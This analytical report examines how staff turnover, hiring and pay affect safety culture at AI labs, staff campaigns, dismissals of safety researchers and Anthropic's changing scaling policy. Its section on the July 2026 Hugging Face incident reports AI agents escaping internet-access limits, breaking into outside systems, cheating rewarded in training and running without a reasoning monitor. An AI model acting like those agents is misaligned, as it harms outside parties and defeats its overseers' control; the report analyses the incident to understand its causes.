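Monthly records of how much computing power each project used would be the most useful evidence. A lab could use them to make the same kind of comparison as the study of scientists' deaths. Suppose a team's share of computing power falls from 10% to 6% in the year after its leader resigns, while the shares of similar teams whose leaders stayed fall from 10% to 7% on average. Three of the four percentage points probably have a cause that affected all the teams, and the resignation might account for the remaining one. The lab would also need to check that the teams' shares had followed similar paths in the previous year, to rule out a change that began before the resignation.

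The lab would have to use the dates when people made decisions, not when they announced them. Budget drafts, meeting notes and the leader's first message about leaving would usually be enough to put those decisions in order.

Exits for reasons unrelated to a lab's work are especially useful for testing whether a leader's departure changes that work. Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, moved to a part-time role for health reasons in July 2026. If that business then changed course more than the rest of the company did, her reduced role could be the reason, though OpenAI was reorganising its leadership at the same time. A single case proves little, but studying several labs together would add more leaders who left because of illness, a family move or a visa problem.

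A researcher could find out when each AlphaFold2 author changed projects within DeepMind and when each one left the company. If the authors who moved to Gemini left sooner than those who moved to genomics or fusion, that would be good evidence that the new direction drove people out.

OpenAI could judge how much the board crisis and the departures of Sutskever and Leike affected the Superalignment team's work by comparing how much computing power its researchers had in October 2023, in April 2024 and, added up across their new teams, in October 2024. If they already had very little in October 2023, the board crisis didn't cause the shortage. If they had as much in October 2024 as in April and were doing similar work, the departures changed how the researchers were organised more than what they researched.

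## Whether a lab can hire fast and keep its safety culture

A fast-growing lab could keep all its safety researchers and still end up with a weaker safety culture, because most of its staff would be new. The outcome depends on whom the lab hires, what new hires learn in their first months, and which of them later leave. Researchers have studied all three in other industries, but the evidence from AI labs is thinner. It consists of former employees' accounts, press reports about pay, and the investigations that followed one serious incident.

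### Selection, socialisation and selective exit

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that organisations get their character from the people in them, through a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places that seem to suit them, the organisation picks applicants who resemble its existing staff, and recruits who don't fit tend to leave. Over time the staff become more alike. Because founders choose the first recruits, the organisation may still resemble them long after they have left.

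Socialisation is what newcomers learn from managers and colleagues after they start. An engineer who joined for the salary may begin to care about safety if her first manager thanks her for stopping an experiment that looked wrong, but she may learn to put deadlines first if he asks why the run is late.

Schneider's cycle can either protect or weaken a lab's safety culture. If the founders worried about dangerous AI, careless people would apply elsewhere or soon leave. But if the lab turns into a product company and attracts people who love launching products, a researcher who wants to wait another month before a launch no longer fits. If she resigns, the remaining staff are more alike and less cautious.

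The evidence for the cycle is mixed. In *Do People Make the Place?*, Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1989) presented people with job offers from two organisations and compared the people who chose each. Of the needs measured, only the need for achievement differed between the two groups. This is only weak support for the idea that different organisations attract different kinds of people.

There is better evidence that company cultures last. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Set in Stone*, scored 6,917 companies on how much their executives talked about innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork in calls with investors between 2002 and 2021. Stable differences between companies accounted for 86% of the variation in these scores, and differences between chief executives for 13%. A company that scored one standard deviation higher when it went public scored 0.45 standard deviations higher in later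 years. The link remained after the founders had left both the chief executive role and the board, though it then weakened somewhat over time.

Li and colleagues also found signs of Schneider's cycle. Chief executives whose values seemed not to match the company's were more likely to be gone within three years, and poorly matched employees were more likely to leave. The researchers inferred these values from surnames and countries of origin, which are a crude guide to any individual's values.

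The study does not show that a lab's safety culture will survive its growth. Executives can praise integrity on a call with investors regardless of how their company operates. The study also treats the culture at the time of the stock-market listing as the starting point, and by then a company has usually done much of its fastest growing. Employee reviews showed similar persistence at private companies, which partly answers this second objection. Weak cultures were also as persistent as strong ones. A year after Dara Khosrowshahi took over Uber, he admitted that changing its aggressive culture was taking much longer than he had hoped.

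*Enculturation Trajectories* (Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) used 10.24 million internal emails from one mid-sized technology firm to measure how closely each employee's language matched that of the people she wrote to. Newcomers who adapted quickly were less likely to lose their jobs but no less likely to resign. Employees who had once fitted in well were more likely to resign if their fit later declined.

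This suggests that people who resign from labs often fit in until something changed, rather than being the failed recruits of Schneider's theory. Leike's departure from OpenAI looks like an example. But people can match their colleagues' language without sharing their values, and one firm's emails can't show how common the pattern is.

### Harrison and Carroll's simulation

Hiring, socialisation and exits affect one another, so it is hard to guess their combined effect. J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll therefore built a computer simulation, which they published in 1991 as "Keeping the Faith". In outline, it works like this:

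1. Every employee has a score between 0 and 1 for how fully she shares the values that management wants.
2. The organisation hires enough people to replace leavers and to grow. Recruits' scores depend on who applies and how selective the organisation is.
3. Managers pull each person's score towards 1, while colleagues pull it towards their own level. Newcomers are easier to influence than people who have been there for years.
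4. Some people leave. Anyone might, but those with low scores are more likely to.
5. The program repeats these steps for many periods and tracks the average score.

A simplified version of the socialisation step is

change in C = s × [m × (1 − C) + p × (A − C)]

where C is a person's score, A is her colleagues' average, m and p are the strength of managers' and colleagues' influence, and s is how open she is to it. Take a newcomer with a score of 0.5 and suppose that s is 1, m is 0.2 and p is 0.3. If her colleagues average 0.8, she moves to 0.69. If hiring has already brought them down to 0.6, she moves only to 0.63. Each group of newcomers can therefore make the next one a little harder to teach.

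The simulated cultures in such a model tended to settle at a stable level, even in organisations with both rapid growth and high turnover. Newcomers arrive with lower scores but learn fastest, and many of those who leave are the people who shared the values least. So turnover can even help, by replacing people who are no longer open to persuasion with people who still are.

*The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, by Carroll and Harrison, describes a later version of the model in which everyone influences everyone else to some degree, and the strength of each connection changes with how alike the two people are. The pattern of influence still settled down as people came and went. Carroll and Harrison's 2006 book, *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, extends the approach to declining organisations, top management teams and mergers. Stanford GSB (2006) notes that commentators predict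 one merger will succeed because the two cultures are alike and another because they are different, which is a good reason to want a formal model of mergers.

The 1991 model makes two assumptions that are doubtful for AI labs. The first is that management's values stay fixed. If executives start to care more about speed, the simulated staff will come to share that priority just as stably. The second is that the people who leave are mostly those who share management's values least. Many of those who left OpenAI in 2024 were unusually attached to the company's original purpose, and exits like these remove the people newcomers would have learned from.

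French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* suggests that the company strongly socialised its staff to work fast. He helped to build Codex in seven weeks, often working until 11 or midnight with a newborn at home, and remembered it fondly. He wrote that OpenAI "still has that launching spirit". Top executives regularly joined discussions on the company's messaging system, so they could still influence people far below them. OpenAI evidently passed on part of its culture while it tripled in size, but it is much less clear whether it passed on an equal willingness to stop a launch.

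### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from any lab. Suppose that a lab has 100 employees whose average commitment to safety, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.8. During the year it grows by 150% and 10 of the original employees leave. It ends the year with 250 people, of whom 90 were there at the start and 160 are new. If the recruits average 0.5, the new average is

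(90 × 0.8 + 160 × 0.5) / 250 = 0.61

By comparison, a lab of 100 people might grow by only 10% in a year and lose 20% of its staff. It would end the year with 80 of its original employees and 30 recruits.

| Assumption | Fast-growing lab | Slower lab |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits average 0.5, typical employees leave | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Socialisation closes half the recruits' gap | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| The lab screens recruits, who average 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
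| Recruits average 0.5, all leavers were fully committed | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Recruits average 0.5, leavers also averaged 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

In the fast-growing lab, who leaves hardly matters. Losing ten completely committed people instead of ten typical ones lowers average commitment from 0.61 to 0.60, while good screening raises it to 0.77. In the slower-growing lab, who leaves matters about as much as any other factor in the table. Anthropic is close to the fast-growing case and Google DeepMind is closer to the slower one, so a manager at DeepMind has more reason to worry about which people leave.

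An average doesn't account for how much authority each person has. If one of the ten people who left was the only person at the lab who could persuade the chief executive to delay a launch, the lab lost much more than the fall from 0.61 to 0.60 suggests.

Over several years, average commitment in the fast-growing lab levels off with screening but keeps falling with socialisation, a difference that one year's results don't show. With recruits screened to 0.75, it is 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75 at the end of the first three years, and then stays at 0.75. With unscreened recruits who move halfway towards their colleagues' average, it is 0.70, 0.64 and 0.59, and continues to fall towards 0.5 because each year's recruits learn from people less committed than those before them.

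If recruits instead move halfway towards a fixed standard of 0.8, perhaps because managers teach from the same cases every year, commitment goes 0.70, 0.67, 0.66 and levels off at 0.65. In all these versions, commitment stops changing only when newcomers, after any training, are as committed as everyone else. Hiring and socialisation determine the level at which this happens, while growth and ordinary exits affect how soon the lab reaches it.

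This arithmetic supports Harrison and Carroll's result that a culture can be stable in a company that grows quickly. In practice, though, fast growth probably makes both screening and teaching worse, because a manager with twelve new people to supervise has less time for each than a manager with two.

### Choosing recruits

A lab can try to raise recruits' average commitment by asking candidates about it. Anthropic, for example, interviews candidates about their values as well as testing their skills. Labs don't publish how many otherwise qualified candidates they reject at that stage, or whether people who do well in these interviews later behave differently.

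Screening is hard at this pace even in theory. Suppose applicants' commitment averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the lab wants recruits who average 0.75. If it could measure commitment perfectly, it could hire roughly the most committed quarter of applicants. Interviews measure it much less accurately, partly because candidates can guess which answers the interviewer would like. If interview scores had a correlation of 0.5 with real commitment, the lab could hire only about 1 applicant in 60. To fill the 160 jobs in the example, it would need nearly 10,000 applicants instead of about 600, not counting those who can't do the work.

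Fast hiring also affects who conducts the interviews. By the earlier estimate, roughly 65% of Anthropic's staff have been there for less than a year. If a lab with that share chose interviewers at random, most would be recent recruits, judging whether candidates fit a culture they were still learning. French-Owen listed hiring processes among the things that break when a company grows as quickly as OpenAI did. A lab can avoid relying on new recruits by having veterans conduct the values interviews, although veterans are usually its busiest staff.

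Labs also recruit heavily from a few large companies. Axios counted more than 400 former Apple employees at OpenAI, which would be a little under a tenth of its staff in March 2026. Apple is suing OpenAI and alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to get confidential information from prospective hires.

People who arrive in large groups bring habits with them. French-Owen noticed that engineers from Meta had rebuilt one of Meta's internal data systems at OpenAI. They probably also brought a sense of how much testing is enough. In Carroll and Harrison's later model, similarity affects how much people influence each other, so 400 colleagues from one company could keep learning mainly from one another.

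### Pay, vesting and retention offers

A lab that pays far more than its rivals gets more applicants, but the extra ones are disproportionately people who care about money. Dario Amodei reportedly worries about recruits who come for the pay. In the summer of 2025, when Meta was making enormous offers to researchers, he said on a podcast that Anthropic would not match them person by person, because that would be unfair to colleagues who were just as good. Anyone who turned down such an offer had shown some commitment to staying, which an interview cannot establish.

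That test no longer works well at Anthropic. Nearly all of its employees now hold shares worth more than $1 million, so someone who only wants to be rich could reasonably choose it. Axios reported that some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public, and that some feel they have only a few years to earn this much because they expect AI to take over more of their work. People who feel that way may still be careful at their jobs, but they have less reason to choose an employer for its safety record.

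Vesting rules affect how quickly unsuitable recruits leave. Many companies make new employees wait before any of their promised shares become theirs, a period called a cliff. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before some of his shares would have vested, which suggests a wait of about six months. A recruit who realises in her second month that joining was a mistake has a strong reason to stay until the sixth.

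OpenAI dropped its own six-month vesting cliff in December 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal. Simo told staff that the change would let new people take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any shares. She presumably meant risky projects, but the change should also make it a little easier for a newcomer to report a problem. It also lets people who don't fit leave sooner. By Schneider's logic, that should make the staff more uniform, which may or may not help safety, depending on who feels out of place.

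Labs can also pay existing staff to stay. In August 2025 The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving researchers and engineers special bonuses in instalments over two years. In the worked example of a fast-growing lab, stopping every exit would raise average commitment only from 0.61 to 0.62, because 150 recruits would still join the original 100. Retention offers therefore make more sense for keeping one person's knowledge or authority than for protecting the culture. They can also become expensive. Axios pointed out that labs may end up paying repeatedly to recruit or keep the same small group of people.

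### How departures change who applies

Departures can affect a lab's culture by changing who wants to work there. When Heidecke's departure became public in July 2026, The Next Web described him as one of a string of senior safety figures who had left OpenAI or lost their posts in reorganisations. OpenAI was merging its safety work with research at the time, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff that this would give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. That might attract a safety researcher choosing between job offers, or the earlier departures and reorganisations might put her off.

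In the fast-growing lab, the effect on applicants could be much larger than the direct loss. Suppose half of its applicants have a commitment of 0.8 and half have 0.2, for an average of 0.5. If a few well-publicised resignations then lead half of the committed applicants to go elsewhere, the average falls to 0.4, and the lab ends the year at 0.54 instead of 0.61. That drop is about eight times the one caused by losing ten fully committed employees rather than ten typical ones.

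The lab might not notice, because it would still have plenty of applicants, as OpenAI did after the exits of 2024. Nobody has published figures on whether the mix of OpenAI's applicants changed. Choices like Coxon's move to Anthropic in 2026, partly for its reputation on safety, would change that mix.

A bad reputation can also attract people who want to fix the problem. Christiano may have joined OpenAI's board for that reason, but as a director he would have a vote. An ordinary researcher who joined for the same reason would be much less sure of being heard.

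People who leave a lab also recruit their former colleagues. Obsolete reported that Murati's Thinking Machines attracted Weng and Schulman, who had worked with her at OpenAI. Someone who has worked with a colleague for five years knows whether she is good at her job and whether she is unhappy there, while a recruiter would have to guess.

If each departure leads to an average of k more, the total number of exits is the original number multiplied by 1 / (1 − k). Ten departures become 12.5 if k is 0.2, which a large lab would barely notice, and 50 if k is 0.8. No one has measured k at a lab, and it surely varies. At OpenAI, it was probably low in an ordinary month and very high in the days after the board dismissed Altman, when nearly all employees threatened to leave together.

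These connections can also bring people back, as they may have done when Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI. Returning employees are unusually good recruits for a lab that wants to preserve its culture, since they already know how it works and have seen how another lab does things, though most of their old colleagues may have left.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI's agents got around the limits on their internet access and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Employees who spoke to Wired blamed pressure to ship. OpenAI had been growing quickly and losing safety staff, so newcomers or vacancies could have contributed.

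OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists several causes of the incident. The company's training had rewarded some forms of cheating. Its agents kept working on tasks that may have been impossible, and they took up one another's goals. The company had not applied its public products' safeguards to the tests involved, and it had responded poorly to early warnings. It did not mention inexperienced staff, unfilled jobs or departures.

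One would look for an effect of turnover in how OpenAI handled the early warnings. The team that noticed the agents' message board in late May had also seen agents reach the internet when they shouldn't have. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant those signs were. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of the signals "could have" led to an earlier response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In its blog post of the same day, the company wrote "should have" instead.

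Staff changes can't explain much of this. At the growth and exit rates estimated earlier, only about a tenth of OpenAI's employees in early July would have joined since late May. Nearly everyone who was there when the first signs appeared was presumably still there, so the problem seems to have been that the information didn't reach the right people.

Newcomers could still have made that more likely. Someone who has been at a company for four months often doesn't know whom to tell about something odd, or whether it's odd at all. With more than half of OpenAI's staff in their first year, this is a reasonable suspicion, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how long the people on that team had worked there or whether they tried to warn anyone.

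The timing of the best-known departures does not fit the attack well. News of Heidecke's exit broke on 12 July, when the attack was already under way and well after the May signs. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* covered a report that the company had split up that team at the end of July, which would have been after the attack. It might have mattered if a coming reorganisation distracted safety leaders in June, but nobody involved has publicly said that it did.

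Outside investigators didn't examine this question. METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That period began about six weeks after the team first noticed something wrong, so the investigators could learn a great deal about what the agents did but much less about why the company had failed to act in May and June.

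The employees' explanation has more support, though it isn't proven either. OpenAI resumed its tests within days of the 5 July problem, before it understood what the agents had been doing, as one would expect of a hurried company. But the model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, so pressure to ship could have contributed only indirectly, for example by getting people used to restarting things quickly.

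OpenAI's failure to monitor the tests is a more definite cause. It had a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But on 17 July, Forlini reports, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until three days later.

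A more experienced employee might have insisted on monitoring these tests, but so might a new hire from a bank or a power station. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic retains staff better than the other large labs, so good retention evidently didn't prevent this kind of accident. Rapid hiring may still have played a role, because Anthropic has grown even faster than OpenAI.

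OpenAI says it moved people to security, safety and alignment after the incident, which is the closest its account comes to a staffing explanation. This suggests that the company wanted more people on that work, but the reason could be how it had divided its staff rather than who had left. No public evidence ties the incident to new or missing employees. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by disclosing how long the people who saw the May signs had worked there, whom they told, and whether any post that should have received the warning was vacant.

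## Whether committed staff have held labs to their promises

Staff at AI labs have tried to change their employers' decisions several times since 2023, and the results give some idea of how much leverage they have. Leaked messages, press reports and public statements usually show what staff asked for and what the lab did next, but rarely why the lab did it. Staff have succeeded in changing the labs' politics, but have had much less success in changing what the labs train and release.

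### The threat to leave OpenAI in 2023

In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and then resigned. Their departure would have left the company with almost no staff. The threat was unusually strong because Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had offered Altman a job and, according to the letter, had promised positions for everyone at OpenAI.

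The signers could have acted from loyalty to Altman, from belief in the company's mission, or for money. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The buyers might have withdrawn if Altman and most of the researchers left, so even an employee who thought little of Altman had a good reason to sign.

Money can't be the whole explanation. Victor and Efrati reported in *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens* that Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor resigned on the Friday night of the dismissal. Microsoft hadn't yet offered anyone a job, so they seem to have acted out of loyalty or conviction. Mądry's team assessed the risks of new models, which suggests that people on both sides of the dispute cared about safety. People who believed in the mission could also have reason to sign the letter. According to the letter,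 the board had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission, and someone who had joined to build safe AGI at OpenAI would probably have found that absurd.

All three motives were reasons to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show which mattered most, but money probably best explains why nearly everyone signed. About half of the staff had joined since that February, and many of them must have barely known Altman, but everyone's shares would have lost most of their value if the company had collapsed. Signing also became safer as more people signed. Business Insider reported a few weeks later that some employees had felt pressure from colleagues to sign, and that few wanted to work for Microsoft.

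The staff won within days, but they weren't defending a safety commitment. Three directors who had focused on AGI safety lost their seats. This largely confirmed Kokotajlo's worries about OpenAI's culture, which he told Fortune had begun earlier. He also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained more say over what was appropriate to publish.

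### The campaigns of 2026

The best-known staff campaign of 2026 was a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needs them. The signers made no threat and didn't ask any lab to slow down. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. A day later Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, counted 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By September the total was 1,386.

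Signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was a small risk for most employees because many of their bosses had also signed it, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had resigned in support of Altman three years earlier. Signers also disagreed about what they wanted. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

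OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. Altman said on a podcast the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). In September he told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, The Irish Times reported. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack only a week earlier. His offer also committed OpenAI to very little, because it depended on what competitors did.

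The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which Pamela Mishkin announced in September after Coxon's resignation, wants to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Acting together could give them more leverage, since a lab can replace one researcher who threatens to quit much more easily than fifty. But the coalition is too new to have a record, and Mishkin didn't name a particular promise in the announcement or say what members would do if a lab broke one.

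Staff can more plausibly claim to have changed OpenAI's position on state laws. Researchers and other employees said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed an Illinois bill that requires outside safety audits. The bill passed in May 2026, after their endorsements, and the governor signed it in July (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI safety law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It later backed a California bill on independent audits at the last minute.

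The Hugging Face attack probably explains some of this, but it can't explain the Illinois endorsement, which came first. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that what the company sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy. Other people close to the labs said executives now expect some regulation and want to shape it in their favor. An OpenAI investor, however, told her that AI chief executives have to embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. Someone close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company, which is also evidence of their influence. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner. Staff probably sped up the change, but OpenAI might well have made it without them.

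Committed staff had their clearest success over Greg Brockman's political donations. He and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, and had pledged another $25 million for 2026. By February, some employees were uncomfortable with his political donations, but he was still defending them, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. Leaked messages later showed employees warning that the group was damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026).

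In September Brockman dropped the second donation. He told staff that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here", in a message quoted in Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*. A Democratic congressman credited progressive campaigners, while Brockman mentioned his colleagues in his own explanation. But Brockman said only that he had no plans to give more "at this time", and the group kept the first $25 million. In October it was still spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

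Staff pressure over military work has had mixed results. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Andrias reports in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that more than 600 Google employees asked the company in April 2026 to reject all classified work. Google went ahead with a deal that allows the Pentagon "any lawful use" of its AI.

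By then Google had seen the government penalise another lab for refusing. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had declined a similar deal because it lacked guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* describes how the Trump administration responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation previously reserved for companies with ties to hostile governments. Google's competitors, including OpenAI and Microsoft, made agreements of their own. In Britain, DeepMind staff then voted to unionise, partly over military contracts.

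Anthropic's refusal is the best example of a lab keeping to a stated limit at great expense. It is weaker evidence that staff can force a lab to do so, because Anthropic's leaders also wanted to keep the limit. But Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's later efforts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon, so they may have made it harder for the leaders to give in.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

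On 1 October 2026, the day after news of Brockman's reversal, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed the researchers Korbak, Balesni and Wang. The three had been among the most active insiders pressing for more caution. A supporter quoted by thezvi said they had been central to the July letter, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack and a push for labs to keep their models' reasoning readable.

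OpenAI said it dismissed the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information outside the company's procedures. The trouble apparently began on 1 September, when The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model was more capable but showed less of its reasoning. A few weeks later OpenAI started a leak inquiry. Its security team suspected the three of giving details of the model's design to an outside safety researcher and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to IT之家's *三名被解雇的 OpenAI 安全研究员否认泄密* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal account. Investigators found conversations on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with messages that were deleted automatically. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three together.

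The researchers deny leaking anything. Balesni said the investigators believed the recipient was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had been working on the Hugging Face investigation for METR. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to journalists. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation and wrote that managers told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI separately accused Wang of opening an executive's email. She said she had clicked on one sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately, and asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier.

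On 9 October OpenAI said it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their letter. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It has also said that using Signal wasn't the reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's email access wasn't in itself the problem. Outsiders don't know exactly what the researchers did wrong.

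Both sides could be partly right. Someone who works with outside investigators every day has far more chances to break a confidentiality rule than someone who talks only to colleagues, and is an obvious suspect when something leaks. The researchers' safety work could therefore have got them dismissed even if nobody at OpenAI wanted to punish them for it. Balesni at first said the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. He later said part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation" by paranoid, exhausted people, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

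OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In January 2026 it dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a plan for erotica in ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Repeated disputes like this justify some suspicion, but the public hears mostly about contested dismissals, so the known cases may look worse than the typical one.

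The effect of the dismissals on the remaining staff depends more on what they believe OpenAI's motive was than on the motive itself. Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on. A researcher who sees three respected colleagues lose their jobs for unclear reasons might decide not to call an outside expert about a strange test result, even if company policy allows it. Thezvi noted that current OpenAI employees had said nothing publicly about the dismissals. Nothing like the 2023 letter followed, although far more people worked there by then. The 2023 signers had a single demand, guaranteed jobs elsewhere and a shared financial reason to act, all of which the three researchers' supporters lacked. Those supporters also couldn't be sure that OpenAI was wrong.

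The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to honour its promise to bring in outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let safety staff work openly with outside experts. OpenAI said it agreed, and on 16 November it announced agreements with four groups of embedded assessors. METR was one of them, so Korbak's fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR hasn't come true.

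The assessors got less access to OpenAI than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety group, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Its announcement cited the company's commitments under a voluntary White House agreement but didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge, as Mowshowitz (2026) noticed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

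### Why motivated staff resist a change of mission

The economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak explained in 2005 why an employer might worry about upsetting mission-driven staff. In their model, an employee's effort e is also the chance that her project succeeds. Success is worth π to her employer and θ to her personally, because she cares about the mission. The employer also pays her a bonus b if the project succeeds. If effort costs her e²/2, she chooses e = b + θ, and the employer does best by offering

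b = (π − θ) / 2

which leads to

e = (π + θ) / 2

The more an employee cares about the mission, the harder she works and the less her employer has to pay her, as long as θ is smaller than π and she has no better offer elsewhere.

Suppose that π is 0.8 and θ is 0.4. The bonus is 0.2, the project has a 60% chance of success, and the employer's average gain is 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.36. If the employer abandons the mission and θ drops to zero, it has to double the bonus to 0.4, the chance of success falls to 40%, and the average gain falls to 0.16. The employer would do as well as before only if the new direction made success worth 1.2 instead of 0.8. A change that made each success 30% more profitable would leave the employer worse off.

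This is a good reason to expect mission-driven staff to protect promises they care about. But Besley and Ghatak pointed out that such commitment also makes organisations conservative, since staff may resist a useful change as strongly as a harmful one. For example, a lab's safety researchers might defend an old test after models have learned to recognise it.

The model applies only if staff see the promise as part of the mission. If an employee's mission is to keep a careful company at the frontier, she may think a promise to stop training gets in the way. Her θ might then fall if the company kept the promise, and breaking it would neither reduce her effort nor require the company to pay her more.

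### Anthropic's changing safety policy

Committed staff should have the best chance of holding a lab to its promises at Anthropic. It retains employees better than the other large labs, recruits people who care about its mission, and still has all seven founders. Yet its most important safety promise did not survive, which suggests that staff commitment is not enough.

That promise was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023. The policy ranks models by AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The more dangerous a model's abilities, the stronger the security and other safeguards it needs. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable faster than it could put those safeguards in place. The company's later versions changed the policy in both directions:

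| Version | What Anthropic tightened or added | What it loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Clearer thresholds linking a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs | Maximum time between routine tests rises from three months to six. A promise to define level 4 tests before training a level 3 model disappears |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A further threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and separate thresholds for AI that can do AI research | Little of importance |
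| 2.2, May 2025 | Little of importance | Level 3 security no longer has to stop some insiders with access to the systems that hold the model |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular public risk reports, outside review of some of them, and a published list of safety goals | The promise to hold back unless safeguards are ready, whatever competitors do |

Some of these changes look like ordinary learning. When Anthropic lengthened the testing interval in 2024, it said that the old schedule had sometimes forced its teams to hurry, and admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late. The change of May 2025 is harder to defend that way, because it came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 safeguards. Greenblatt, the researcher who later came up in OpenAI's leak inquiry, publicly criticised the company for lowering the standard just before it had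 to meet it. Anthropic still kept a somewhat burdensome promise by applying the level 3 safeguards when it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, though it hadn't established that it did.

Version 3.0 went much further by separating what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it moved several of the most demanding safeguards into the second group. Anthropic argued that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, that one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards without help, and that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that unilateral promises no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was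 significant.

Anthropic's staff apparently didn't organise against the change in public, though some may have objected privately. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy there, defended the change and took much of the responsibility for it. He argued that rigid promises written long in advance can push a company into bad decisions. Sharma had resigned two weeks earlier, but his letter didn't mention the policy, so calling his departure a protest against the change would be a guess.

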